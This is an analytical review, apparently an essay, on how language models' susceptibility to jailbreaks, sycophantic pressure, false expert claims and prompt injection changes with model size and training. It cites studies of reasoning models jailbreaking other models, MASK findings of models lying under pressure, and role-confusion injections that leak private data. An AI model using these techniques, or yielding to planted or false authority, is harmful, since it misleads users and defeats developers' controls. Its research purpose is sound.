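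The competitions so far show little sign of the decline in human attackers' success that Panfilov and colleagues think possible. However, competitors are not really a fixed attacker, because they learn from each other, see how each model responds, and can reuse what works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to beat the weaker ones. In transfer tests described in *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, prompts from three attack methods succeeded more often on average when transferred to another model than against the model they were developed on. The survey suggests that this happens when the original model is the stronger or better defended of the two. A person with a collection of such prompts can therefore do better than their own skill would predict.

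Models can also persuade other models without human help. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) describes reasoning models that planned their attacks privately and then persuaded other models to comply over several turns, often by presenting harmful requests as educational or hypothetical. Some succeeded against models of their own generation.

A later update of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) puts their overall success rate at 97.14%. That is higher than the 69% for equal opponents, but the two figures may not be comparable. An overall rate can count a request as answered if any attacker gets it past any target, which would make it a poor guide to how often a typical attacker succeeds against a typical target.

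The same survey describes attackers with only 1 billion parameters that were trained by reinforcement learning to make other models misbehave and succeeded against much larger models. Under the median fit, an attacker that scores 0.15 on MMLU-Pro would have about a 0.5% chance of success against a target that scores 0.85. An attacker trained for this one task can be far more effective because its benchmark score does not measure the skill it has learned.

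## Social pressure on factual answers: firmness and sensitivity measured separately

Factual questions avoid two problems with using harmful requests to test persuasion: a model may comply without being persuaded, or may fail to write anything useful. An evaluator can check that the model answers a factual question correctly without pressure, then see whether it changes its answer when a user suggests a wrong one. The first studies of sycophancy and model size mostly used a different kind of question, and they found that larger models were more sycophantic.

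### Early results, on questions with no right answer

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models agreed more often with a user's stated opinion, and reinforcement learning from human feedback did not reduce this, according to the summary in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

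Jerry Wei and colleagues then ran three of the same tests on Google's PaLM models and their instruction-tuned versions. The tests covered politics, philosophy and research on language processing, with 1,000 examples each. Every prompt described the user in a way that revealed their view. Agreement with that view rose by 19.8 percentage points between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models, and by another 10.0 points at 540 billion. Instruction tuning added 26.0 points at 8 billion parameters.

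None of these questions has a correct answer. When the researchers removed the description of the user, the models showed no strong preference for the answers that would have matched the user's view. The models therefore had no firm answers to abandon, so the tests measured only how much a stated opinion changed their responses. Jerry Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at identifying which option matches the user's opinion. A small model might have the same tendency to agree but fail to identify the matching option.

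Another test, this one with right answers, asked models whether they agreed with 2,500 absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. With no opinion in the prompt, all the instruction-tuned PaLM models except the smallest rejected the sums nearly every time. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and agreed with the sum, models of every size tended to agree too. The test shows no clear advantage for either large or small models. "Disagree" was always the right answer, and in preliminary tests the models could not reliably recognise correct sums, so some of their success at rejecting false ones may have come from a tendency to disagree.

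Model size had a clearer effect on how well the remedy worked. The remedy was further training on examples in which a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion. Afterwards, the larger models rejected the false sums almost every time, whatever the user said. The 8-billion-parameter model began to agree with every false sum, perhaps because it could never reliably distinguish true claims from false ones.

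Sycophancy did not rise with size in every model family. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes a rerun of one of Anthropic's opinion tests on OpenAI's base models, which showed little or no sycophancy. Only some later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

### Margin and push

Studies of factual questions have also disagreed about the effect of model size. Victor De Marez, Luna De Bruyne and Walter Daelemans review several of them in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. In one, larger models within a family were better at resisting false claims from experts. In another, larger Llama 2 chat models were more easily influenced by explanations supporting an answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans argue that such studies can't be reconciled as long as they only count changed answers,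 because the count depends on both how firmly a model held its answer and how strongly the pressure affected it.

They measure the two separately, starting from the probabilities a model gives to the true answer and to one false answer:

*S* = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

The truth margin, *S*₀, is the value of *S* before any pressure. If *S*ₜ is the value under pressure, the shift is

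Δ*S* = *S*ₜ − *S*₀

A negative shift pushes the model towards the false answer. A model that starts with the right answer switches to the false one if the push is larger than the margin (−Δ*S* > *S*₀).

Suppose a small model has a margin of 2 and a large one has a margin of 6:

| Model | Margin | Push | Margin under pressure | Probability of the true answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
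| Small | 2 | 3 | −1 | 88% | 27% |
| Large | 6 | 5 | +1 | 99.8% | 73% |

The small model changes its answer and the large one does not, although the large one moves further on the logarithmic scale. In probabilities, which count only the two answers, the small model moves further, with a drop of 61 points compared with 27 for the large one. Whether the large model is "more sensitive" therefore depends partly on the measurement scale.

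### Which kinds of pressure changed answers

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt offered the true answer and a plausible false one, and the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. They kept a question for a model only if that model preferred the true answer without pressure and produced it at least once in 20 attempts with no options shown. Models answered most of these questions reliably, with a median of 19 correct attempts out of 20. Combining the questions with 13 additions to the prompt gave about 147,000 observations.

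Eight of the additions endorsed the false answer. The other five were controls that added a social setting, such as a user who claimed to be a professor, without endorsing anything.

| Addition to the prompt | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the false answer | 55% |
| The user is very sure of it | 47% |
| A random person vouches for it | 46% |
| The user offers a reward for it | 33% |
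| Most people believe it | 21% |
| The user suggests it but is very unsure | 17% |
| Any of the five controls | under 1% |

Two intermediate levels of certainty gave rates of 24% and 34%, so each increase in the user's certainty raised the rate by more than the one before. In the controls, a professor who endorsed no answer changed hardly any answers, so the models were responding to the endorsement of a particular answer and not just to the professor's status.

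The kinds of pressure ranked in mostly the same order across individual models. But other researchers disagree about how much authority adds, and these rates are averages over models that differ greatly in size.

### What changed with size

To isolate size, the researchers compared the smallest and largest models within each family on questions that both answered correctly without pressure. They did this separately for base models and instruction-tuned ones. In the table, a positive number always favours the larger model, so a positive change in sensitivity means a smaller push:

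| Median change from smallest to largest | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Truth margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Sensitivity | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Margin under pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |
| Cases in which the larger model kept the higher margin | 81.0% | 94.1% |

(The first two rows don't add up exactly to the third because all three are medians.)

For base models, a gain of 2.88 multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by about 18, while the extra push of 0.85 divides them by only 2.3. Larger base models moved slightly more under pressure but started with a much larger lead for the true answer. This fits the earlier idea that a larger model may take in a message better and still be less likely to yield to it. However, the sensitivity results were mixed, as the push grew on some questions and shrank on others.

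Larger instruction-tuned models started with a much bigger margin, and the same wording affected them less. Flip rates also fell strongly with size, on questions with narrow margins as well as wide ones.

The flip rates of base models showed no clear trend with size, even though the larger model usually kept the higher margin. One likely reason is that larger models' flip rates cover more hard questions, on which their margins may be small. Flip rates alone would not have shown the improvement in margin.

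### The problem of comparing scales

Instruction tuning often makes a model give more extreme probabilities, which stretches the scale used to measure margins and pushes. If tuning multiplies every difference by four, a margin of 1.5 becomes 6 and a push of 1 becomes 4. The model then looks four times as firm and four times as sensitive, but the same answers flip as before.

The tuned models' margins were spread 3.9 times as widely as those of their base versions. In raw units, tuning raised the median margin by 10.75 but also increased sensitivity by 2.67. When De Marez and colleagues divided each model's results by the spread of its own margins, the gain in margin was still large, at 1.10 standard deviations, but sensitivity was only 0.15 lower than in the base versions, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

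Tuning therefore seems to have helped mainly by making models firmer. On identical questions, it lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. The reduction was largest when users stated their own belief (9.1 points) and close to zero when they offered a reward (0.7 points). When offered a reward, the tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had given up, but gave up 301 that the base models had kept.

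The comparisons between sizes also use raw units, so they have the same problem. A stretched scale can't explain why social pressure moved larger tuned models less, because stretching makes shifts look bigger. It could explain the slight rise in sensitivity among base models, if the larger ones just give more extreme probabilities. The base-model result (−0.85) is therefore the least secure of the four main results on size.

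### Why tuning can make small models worse

The study compares 23 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, using each model's flip rate under the kind of pressure that worked best against it. The tuned version was more robust in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3 14B.

Tuning had a statistically clear advantage in models above 7 billion parameters. Below that size, the results were mixed. The median change was 42 percentage points when tuning made a small model worse and 9 points when it helped.

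The separate measurements suggest why. In models with up to 2 billion parameters, tuning increased the margin only modestly and made the model more sensitive, even after correcting for scale. A small model may learn from tuning to take account of what users tell it without having enough knowledge to counter a false claim. De Marez and colleagues simulated flip rates without the average differences in margin and sensitivity, and about 80% of the interaction between size and tuning disappeared.

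As size increased, only Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 switched once from being harmed by tuning to being helped by it. In the other four families, the effect went back and forth, so not every family shares the 7-billion-parameter threshold. Size and its interaction with tuning account for only a little over a third of the variation between models in their worst flip rates, so a buyer can't rely on parameter count alone.

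### More answers and larger models

The experiment tested models only up to 32 billion parameters and offered them only two answers, one of which the user was promoting. If they could respond freely, models under pressure could also refuse to answer or choose something else. The 28,704 pairs of observations used to compare base and tuned models come from only 87 distinct questions.

A later study avoids some of these limits. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,600 questions to 14 instruction-tuned models, some with more than 32 billion parameters. The models answered in a word or phrase of their own, and the researchers counted how often a user's wrong suggestion turned a correct answer into an incorrect one.

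The rate at which models gave up correct answers fell as they grew, mostly between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, and then levelled off. Every model still gave up some. The larger models' rates were probably based on more hard questions, so size may have helped more than it appeared to.

Question difficulty did affect how often wrong suggestions overturned correct answers. The researchers graded each question by how many of three reference models could answer it. On geography, the rate was 10.7% for the easiest questions and 43.2% for the hardest. The study did not measure margins, but this fits the idea that firmly held answers are harder to overturn.

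Average accuracy fell most, by 29 percentage points, when the wording presented the false answer as a belief shared by the user and the model ("we think"). The next most damaging wording lowered it by 16 points. Seo and colleagues caution that "we" may change the task, because the model could be continuing a scenario in which it already holds the belief.

Larger models in most families were also more likely to accept a user's correct suggestion after getting a question wrong. But when the suggestion was wrong too, they were no better than small models at finding the right answer. Size seems to have helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones more than it helped them notice their own mistakes.

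Aiming for a model whose answers no claim can change would therefore be a mistake. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that factual sycophancy is a fault in how models ordinarily use information from the prompt, in which they give too much weight to the user's unsupported assertion. Training that suppresses this response could also make a model ignore useful corrections.

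*SycoPhantasy* (2026) found an even stronger link between larger size and lower sycophancy in small open models that score images of fantasy characters. The correlation between sycophancy and the logarithm of parameter count was −0.96. But that figure and its reported significance level imply a sample of only six models, so adding one or two could change it considerably.

### Pressure after the model has answered

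All of these factual tests presented the false claim with the question. Users often object after they have seen an answer, and a model that resists a false claim in the question may not resist a later objection.

Yao and colleagues tested both kinds of pressure on 13 versions of open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. They measured firmness, or how strongly a model initially favored its answer, separately from how far the pressure pushed it away from that answer. Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to an unreliable person's. When the user merely objected to a model's answer, base models largely kept it. Every model with post-training dropped its answer more often than its base version did, at every level of firmness.

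When the objection named another answer, most of the tuned models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. In the previous experiments, larger models were protected mainly by their larger margins. If those margins protect them as little in conversation, larger models could lose much of their advantage. Yao and colleagues did not vary size enough to test this.

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) compared models of different sizes in conversation. They selected 1,236 yes/no questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, then had GPT-4o write false arguments to use against six models over up to four turns. After each turn, they asked the original question separately, so that a model could not pass by rejecting the argument in conversation while changing its answer.

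The table shows the robustness scores without any extra persuasion tactics. A higher score means that fewer answers changed from right to wrong:

| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 21.7% |
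| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

The smallest model gave way almost immediately, with 82.5% of its changes coming after the first persuasive message. Huang and colleagues emphasize the two Qwen models more, because the larger one scored 16.8 points lower on average. They say this comparison isolates the effect of scale.

That conclusion is too strong, because most of the gap comes from the hate-speech questions, which ask for judgements that people may reasonably dispute. The larger Qwen model did slightly better on general knowledge and held out for longer, but it did 11.6 points worse on medical questions. The two models may also have had different post-training, and the researchers used a hosted "Turbo" version of the small one but ran the large one on their own server. The Llama models show the opposite order, although they too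 come from different releases.

The reversal is still a reason not to assume that the trend in single prompts continues in conversation. It fits Yao and colleagues' finding that post-training can teach a model to give in to objections, since a developer might give its larger models more of that training. Huang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not test it.

Training models to resist persuasion also had uneven effects. After fine-tuning on 400 of its own failures, Qwen 72B improved from 33.1% to 63.1% on a separate set of vulnerable questions, while Qwen 7B improved only from 39.2% to 41.4%. This is consistent with larger models learning more from safety training. But size did not guarantee a benefit, since Llama 3.3 70B barely improved, from 13.1% to 13.7%.

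### Judges who hear one side or both

Some decisions require a model to be open to argument. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used language models as judges in 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Human judges had disagreed about every case, so there was no agreed right answer from which to measure a truth margin.

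Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side. Three of them also served as judges. The researchers tested 20 judges, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. They assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if arguments made no difference. A judge was more persuadable the further the stronger advocate's win rate rose above 50%.

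When two advocates competed, size had a mixed effect. Larger commercial models were usually less persuadable than smaller ones from the same company, but GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable judge. Qwen3 8B was also less persuadable than Qwen3 32B.

Two more experiments suggest that GPT-5 nano was not being firm. In one, the judges first decided a case with no arguments and then saw only an argument for the other side. In the other, the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, which should make no difference to the verdict. These are the results with little or no reasoning:

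| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Changed verdict after a one-sided argument | Same argument, after seeing its own verdict | Changed verdict when the order was swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 62% | 19% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 82% | 77% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 18% | 66% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 29% | 88% | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65% | 81% | 65% | 20% |
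| Qwen3 8B | 62% | 81% | 84% | 28% |

GPT-5 nano changed its verdict 58% of the time when the order of the two sides was swapped, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. This small model appeared hard to persuade when given both sides because it failed to take in the arguments well enough to tell reliably which was stronger. When given only one side, it usually agreed with that side.

Suttle and Lillis conclude that larger models are generally less persuadable by a one-sided argument. The commercial models support this, but the open models do so less clearly. When the models weren't shown their earlier verdict, Qwen3 32B changed its decision at least as often as Qwen3 8B. The DeepSeek models, which the researchers class as large, changed theirs about three-quarters of the time. Differences in training between developers could explain these results better than size does.

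The fourth column shows another effect of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 18% of cases when it saw only the argument, but in 66% when a user made the same argument in reply to its decision. Both Claude models changed their verdicts much more often in conversation, though the larger one still did so less often than the smaller one. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict less often once it had seen its earlier one. An evaluator who used only one format could find GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost equally easy to persuade or very different, depending on the format.

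### Knowing the truth and stating it

A model may also say something false under pressure even though its answer in a neutral setting would stay the same. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 1,500 examples. Each example pairs neutral questions about a fact with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a role in which the truth would be inconvenient. The benchmark treats consistent answers to the neutral questions as the model's belief. It counts a statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, but does not count an evasive reply as one.

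The benchmark avoids prompts that offer new evidence, since a model might reasonably change its answer in response. It therefore measures how readily a model goes along with a false statement more than how easily arguments sway it. Among ten prominent models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

Across 27 models, those trained with more compute were more accurate on the neutral questions (rank correlation +0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). Ren and colleagues conclude that scale improves knowledge without making models more honest. The models came from five developers and differed in post-training, so the negative correlation does not show that compute causes dishonesty. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its time, lied in only 28.0% of examples.

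The scoring may also exaggerate the trend. The benchmark counts a false statement as a lie only if the model answered the neutral questions consistently, because otherwise it has no belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often, so they have more chances to be scored as lying. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 50% of the examples and contradicts it in half of those, while a large model has one in 90% and contradicts it in 40% of those. Their lie rates are 25% and 36%, so the large model looks less honest even though it is less likely to contradict a belief when it has one.

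## Fabricated authority: whether better reading of context makes it work better

Some of the false suggestions in these studies came with the supposed backing of an expert. The results on many-shot jailbreaking suggest a simple argument that false claims of authority should work better on larger models:

1. Larger models learn faster from what their prompts contain.
2. A claim of authority is part of what a prompt contains.
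3. A claim of authority should therefore move larger models further, even when it is false.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 learned harmful patterns faster, but Anthropic's older models learned two ordinary tasks at the same rate at every size. The second step is true, but examples and claims of authority influence a model differently. A model can continue the pattern in a hundred examples without believing anything, whereas a sentence saying that a physician favours answer B gives it no pattern to continue. That sentence affects the model's answer only if the model associates physicians with being right and takes the sentence at face value.

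### One claim against many examples

In the Bayesian account of many-shot attacks, each example multiplies the odds of the unwanted behaviour by *L*. If a larger model's *L* is twice a smaller one's, twenty examples raise the larger model's log-odds by 13.9 more than the smaller model's, while a single claim raises them by only 0.69 more. An advantage in learning from context that decides a many-shot attack could therefore be too small to notice with one false endorsement.

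The same rule gives a rough idea of how far an endorsement ought to move a careful reader. Suppose a question has four options, and a physician picks the right one 95% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other three. A genuine endorsement is then 57 times as likely if the endorsed answer is right as if some other answer is. But the writer of the prompt may have invented the endorsement, in which case assume it could name any option with equal probability. The table counts only the true answer and the falsely endorsed one:

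| Chance that the endorsement is genuine | Odds of the endorsed answer multiply by | Belief in the truth, starting from 90% | Starting from 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57 | 14% | 78% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 67% | 98% |
| 10% | 1.4 | 86% | 99.3% |

A model that reads better might find the endorsement more persuasive because it knows more about how reliable physicians are. It might also discount the endorsement because it suspects that people put invented ones in prompts. And if it knows more medicine, it starts nearer to 99.5% than to 90%. All three effects could grow with model size, so the third step of the argument does not follow from the first two.

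When a prompt claims that a developer has approved a harmful request, medical knowledge doesn't help a model resist it. The model can rely only on suspicion of the claim and its refusal training.

### Recognising rank and acting on it

Fairly small models already recognise professional rank. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, law and medicine. A line after each question said that a person at one of four levels of expertise favoured a particular answer, which could be right or wrong. One of the models was an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without an endorsement. The endorsements changed its accuracy as follows:

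| Who endorsed the answer | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

The physician's support for a wrong answer lowered accuracy almost as much as support for the right answer raised it. The students' support for the right answer lowered accuracy, as if the model treated a beginner's opinion as evidence against that answer.

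Mammen and colleagues also report that reasoning models were about as susceptible as other models. However, the researchers read the answers directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the reasoning models had no chance to reason before answering.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) used the same medical ranks to examine what happens inside three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A physician's false hint reduced accuracy from roughly 60% to 15% for Llama 3.1, 29% for Qwen3 and 34% for Gemma 2. In Gemma 2, the hint had no measurable effect until a late layer, where the physician's answer abruptly overtook the correct one.

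Joswin and colleagues trained simple classifiers on questions without a hint to read the right answer from the models' internal states. In Gemma 2's late layers, the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time. On questions where the physician had changed the model's answer, they were right only about 5% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the hint erased the model's knowledge of the right answer. But the classifiers may have learned to detect which letter the model was about to give. If so, they would give the physician's letter after a hint even if the model still held the right answer in some other form.

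One of their examples suggests that it did. They asked Gemma 2 to reason step by step about a patient with untreated diabetes, in a prompt that said a physician had endorsed one of the wrong options. The model correctly worked out that the urine would be acidic and low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, which listed high bicarbonate. It used the hint without being persuaded about the physiology. Understanding a claim, believing it and acting on it are therefore separate steps, and a larger model could get better at understanding claims without changing how it acts on them.

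### False expert claims by model size

The most direct evidence on size comes from Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*. They asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects, first plainly and then with an added sentence in which the user claimed relevant expertise and confidently asserted a wrong answer. Their main measure is the follow rate, the share of all questions on which the model gave the asserted answer.

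The follow rate partly reflects ignorance, because a model that was already going to give the wrong answer counts as having followed the expert. This happened on 230 questions with the smallest Qwen model, or 18% of the total. The last column below avoids the problem by using the published counts of individual outcomes to show how often a model exchanged a correct answer for the expert's wrong one:

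| Model | Accuracy without the claim | Follow rate | Correct answers given up for the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.0% | 94.0% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.2% | 69.4% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 67.0% | 35.9% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.1% | 78.9% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62.3% | 51.5% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.1% | 40.2% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.8% | 60.9% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 74% |
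| GPT-4o mini | 65.1% | 18.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 16.1% | 7% |

In both open families, the larger models were much harder to mislead, which is the opposite of what the three-step argument predicts. The differences are far too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI's models show that training can easily outweigh any such trend. GPT-4 had more knowledge than GPT-3.5 but gave up correct answers more often, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o rarely did. The small gap between the follow rates of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o disappears in the last column, so it seems to reflect a difference in knowledge rather than in how they responded to an expert.

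PARROT cannot show how much of the effect came from authority, because it has no version in which a non-expert asserts the same answer just as firmly. De Marez and colleagues made this comparison and found that an expert's endorsement changed 55% of answers, while a random person's changed 46%. If the proportions were similar in PARROT, its trend with size mostly reflects how models respond to any confident suggestion.

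An earlier study found that a larger model was easier to influence. Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024), in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, had one Llama 2 chat model argue for each possible answer in turn, and another choose an answer after reading the argument. Averaged over eight sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the recommended answer 67% to 71% of the time, depending on which model wrote the argument. The 13-billion model did so 69% to 72% of the time, and the 70-billion model 92% to 93%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 86.5% for what seems to be the same test of the largest model, so the exact gap is uncertain.)

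The score also counts cases in which the recommended answer was right, so following the advice was sometimes useful. A model that ignored every argument would score 25% on four-option questions, so 92% still shows a strong tendency to follow. The paper does not separate good advice from bad when it compares model sizes. Anagnostidis and Bulian had expected larger models to be more easily influenced, and they attribute this to how developers trained models at the time.

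Their comparison of sizes varied which model wrote the argument and which model read it, but not the authority behind it. They tested authority separately by giving the arguing model roles ranging from a six-year-old child to a university professor. Roles with more authority had more influence, but the effect was small. The model also wrote in the style of its role, so some of the effect may have come from better writing rather than authority.

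One of their smaller experiments bears on whether better reading is a weakness. They gave Llama 2 70B mathematics problems with random wrong answers. It accepted 98% of the wrong answers given without an explanation but only 16% of those given with one. The explanations contained mistakes that the model could notice, and may also have supplied some of the working it needed. A bare claim of authority contains no reasoning to check, so being able to spot a bad argument doesn't protect a model against it.

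Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, come closest to separating authority from evidence. They challenged four models' opinions on 12 health claims, using sources that ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO). The supposed evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people to a large randomised trial. The models gave their opinions on a seven-point scale, and the researchers scored each challenge as

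trust elasticity = movement towards the challenger's view ÷ (authority level × evidence level)

with both levels running from 1 to 4. They also calculated an authority substitution rate. This is how often, when the evidence was weak, a professor or the WHO moved a model further than a Reddit user or a dietitian did. Averaging the published rates over the 12 claims gives the last column:

| Model | Trust elasticity, above the model's own baseline | Authority substitution rate |
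|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.261 | 0.34 |
| Grok-3 | 0.259 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.135 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.75 |

Qi and Lerman describe Llama as the largest model and the most persuadable, but the developers of Grok-3 and GPT-4o have not published their sizes, and Llama is only negligibly more persuadable than Grok-3. The four models also come from different families, and each wrote the claims that the researchers used against it.

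The two measures rank the models in opposite orders, partly because trust elasticity divides by authority, which gives most weight to movement caused by weak sources. A model that moves two points for every source and every kind of evidence averages 0.54, while one that moves two points only for the WHO averages 0.07. Llama's high score therefore suggests that it moved for almost any source. Its low substitution rate fits this, since a model that has already moved for a Reddit user has less room to move further for a professor.

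The formula also makes the models look safer than they were on plainly false claims, such as that 5G signals break apart human DNA. All four had low trust elasticity on these claims, which the paper calls immunity. Yet they moved one to two points on average when the WHO was the supposed source. That movement looks small only because the formula divides it by an authority level of 4 and by the level of the evidence.

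### Why studies disagree about the strength of authority

Part of the disagreement is about whose authority a prompt invokes. Seo and colleagues found that average accuracy varied by no more than 2 percentage points between users who called themselves experts in the subject, experts in something else or non-experts. Telling the model that the user would evaluate its response had just as little effect. But attributing the wrong answer to an outside expert lowered accuracy by 16 points, the largest drop for any wording except "we think".

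The outside expert's statement was also more definite than the users' statements, because the expert "said" what the answer was and the users only said what they thought it was. That can't be the whole explanation, because an equally definite statement attributed to ChatGPT had less effect. Models may give more weight to a reported expert than to a user's description of themselves, although a user can invent either.

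*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also found that a user's claimed expertise made little difference, and argues that models have no internal representation of authority. Joswin and colleagues, however, found that rank had a graded effect on their models' internal states. The two results are compatible if a model represents the rank of a third person but is mostly unaffected by what users say about their own.

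The position of the claim in the prompt may also matter. Joswin and colleagues put the hint after the question and say that *When Truth Is Overridden* put it before. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) moved an authority's false claim from the beginning of the prompt to the end without changing a word. All five models then gave in more often, by 2.6 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and by as much as 9.9 points for the others, which is comparable to the 9-point gap between an expert and a random person. Several authorities who agreed with one another also had a much stronger effect than one.

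Studies also use different comparisons. An expert's endorsement of an answer appears to have a large effect when compared with no endorsement, but a much smaller one when compared with a random person's endorsement of the same answer. Studies of harmful requests differ in the same way. Meincke and colleagues compared a famous AI developer with an unknown person, while Zeng and colleagues compared an authority's endorsement with the plain request, so their results don't measure the same thing.

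Averages over many models can also hide models that don't respond to authority. Mammen and colleagues describe a consistent increase with the endorser's rank, but Llama 3.1 8B did not show one on their mathematics questions. Its accuracy rose by about 3 points when an undergraduate, a graduate student or a professor endorsed an answer, and by exactly the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong. The model scored only 22% without an endorsement, which is close to guessing, so it was probably not using the endorsements meaningfully. On medical questions, however, Joswin and colleagues found that a physician's false hint hurt this model more than any other they tested.

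### Claims about who is speaking

A prompt can also be misleading about who wrote it. The special tags in a chat model's input identify each speaker and mark the developer's instructions and text from outside sources. Developers train models to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and both over text from a web page. A larger model's factual knowledge offers little protection against false claims about who wrote the text, because nothing it learned in training reveals who typed a particular sentence.

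Models can learn what unfamiliar speaker labels mean from the conversation itself. Anthropic measured how a model's internal state differed between the user's tag and the assistant's across 1,000 ordinary conversations. The researchers then replaced the tags in 100 other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange". Within a few exchanges, the model's internal response to each word came to resemble its response to the tag the word replaced. This happened even when the assistant spoke first and the model initially reversed the two roles.

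Working out made-up labels is learning from a pattern, so the first step of the argument applies to it more directly than to a one-line claim. Larger models might need fewer exchanges to work out the labels, as Ackerman and Panickssery suspected when made-up labels failed to work on an 8-billion-parameter model. But Anthropic's experiment does not compare model sizes. Learning which word stands for the assistant is also useful in any unfamiliar format, and it becomes a weakness only if the model gives the learned label the same authority as the real tag.

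In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models may rely more on how text sounds than on its tag. They put identical passages of web text inside five different tags and trained classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal state. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could not learn to recognise any role by its style.

The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the classifiers gave text from the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed and still 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. In a similar test on several models, text that sounded like a user but carried the tag for outside material still registered mainly as the user's. Plain statements about who wrote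 a passage could have the same effect.

These internal readings also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak private data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the planted text least resembled a trusted role internally and 70% of the time when it most resembled one. This correlation fits the idea that a model can obey text posing as a trusted role without evaluating any claim of authority, though it doesn't prove that the confusion caused the failures.

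The same paper offers a little evidence about size. When a web page contained a fake command from the user, gpt-oss-20b obeyed it in 26% of runs, while gpt-oss-120b and the other models each did so in at most 2%. But when the planted text imitated a trusted role more closely, attacks succeeded in 56% to 70% of runs on every model. The larger model may have learned to recognise a common kind of attack without getting better at telling who is speaking.

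Training models to rank their sources has not fully solved this. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models conflicting instructions about simple matters such as formatting. The models did not reliably put the developer's instruction above the user's. They often favored one kind of instruction regardless of who gave it, and further training helped only modestly. A model that doesn't follow the order of authority can hardly use it to reject a false claim of higher authority.

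### An experiment that would test the argument

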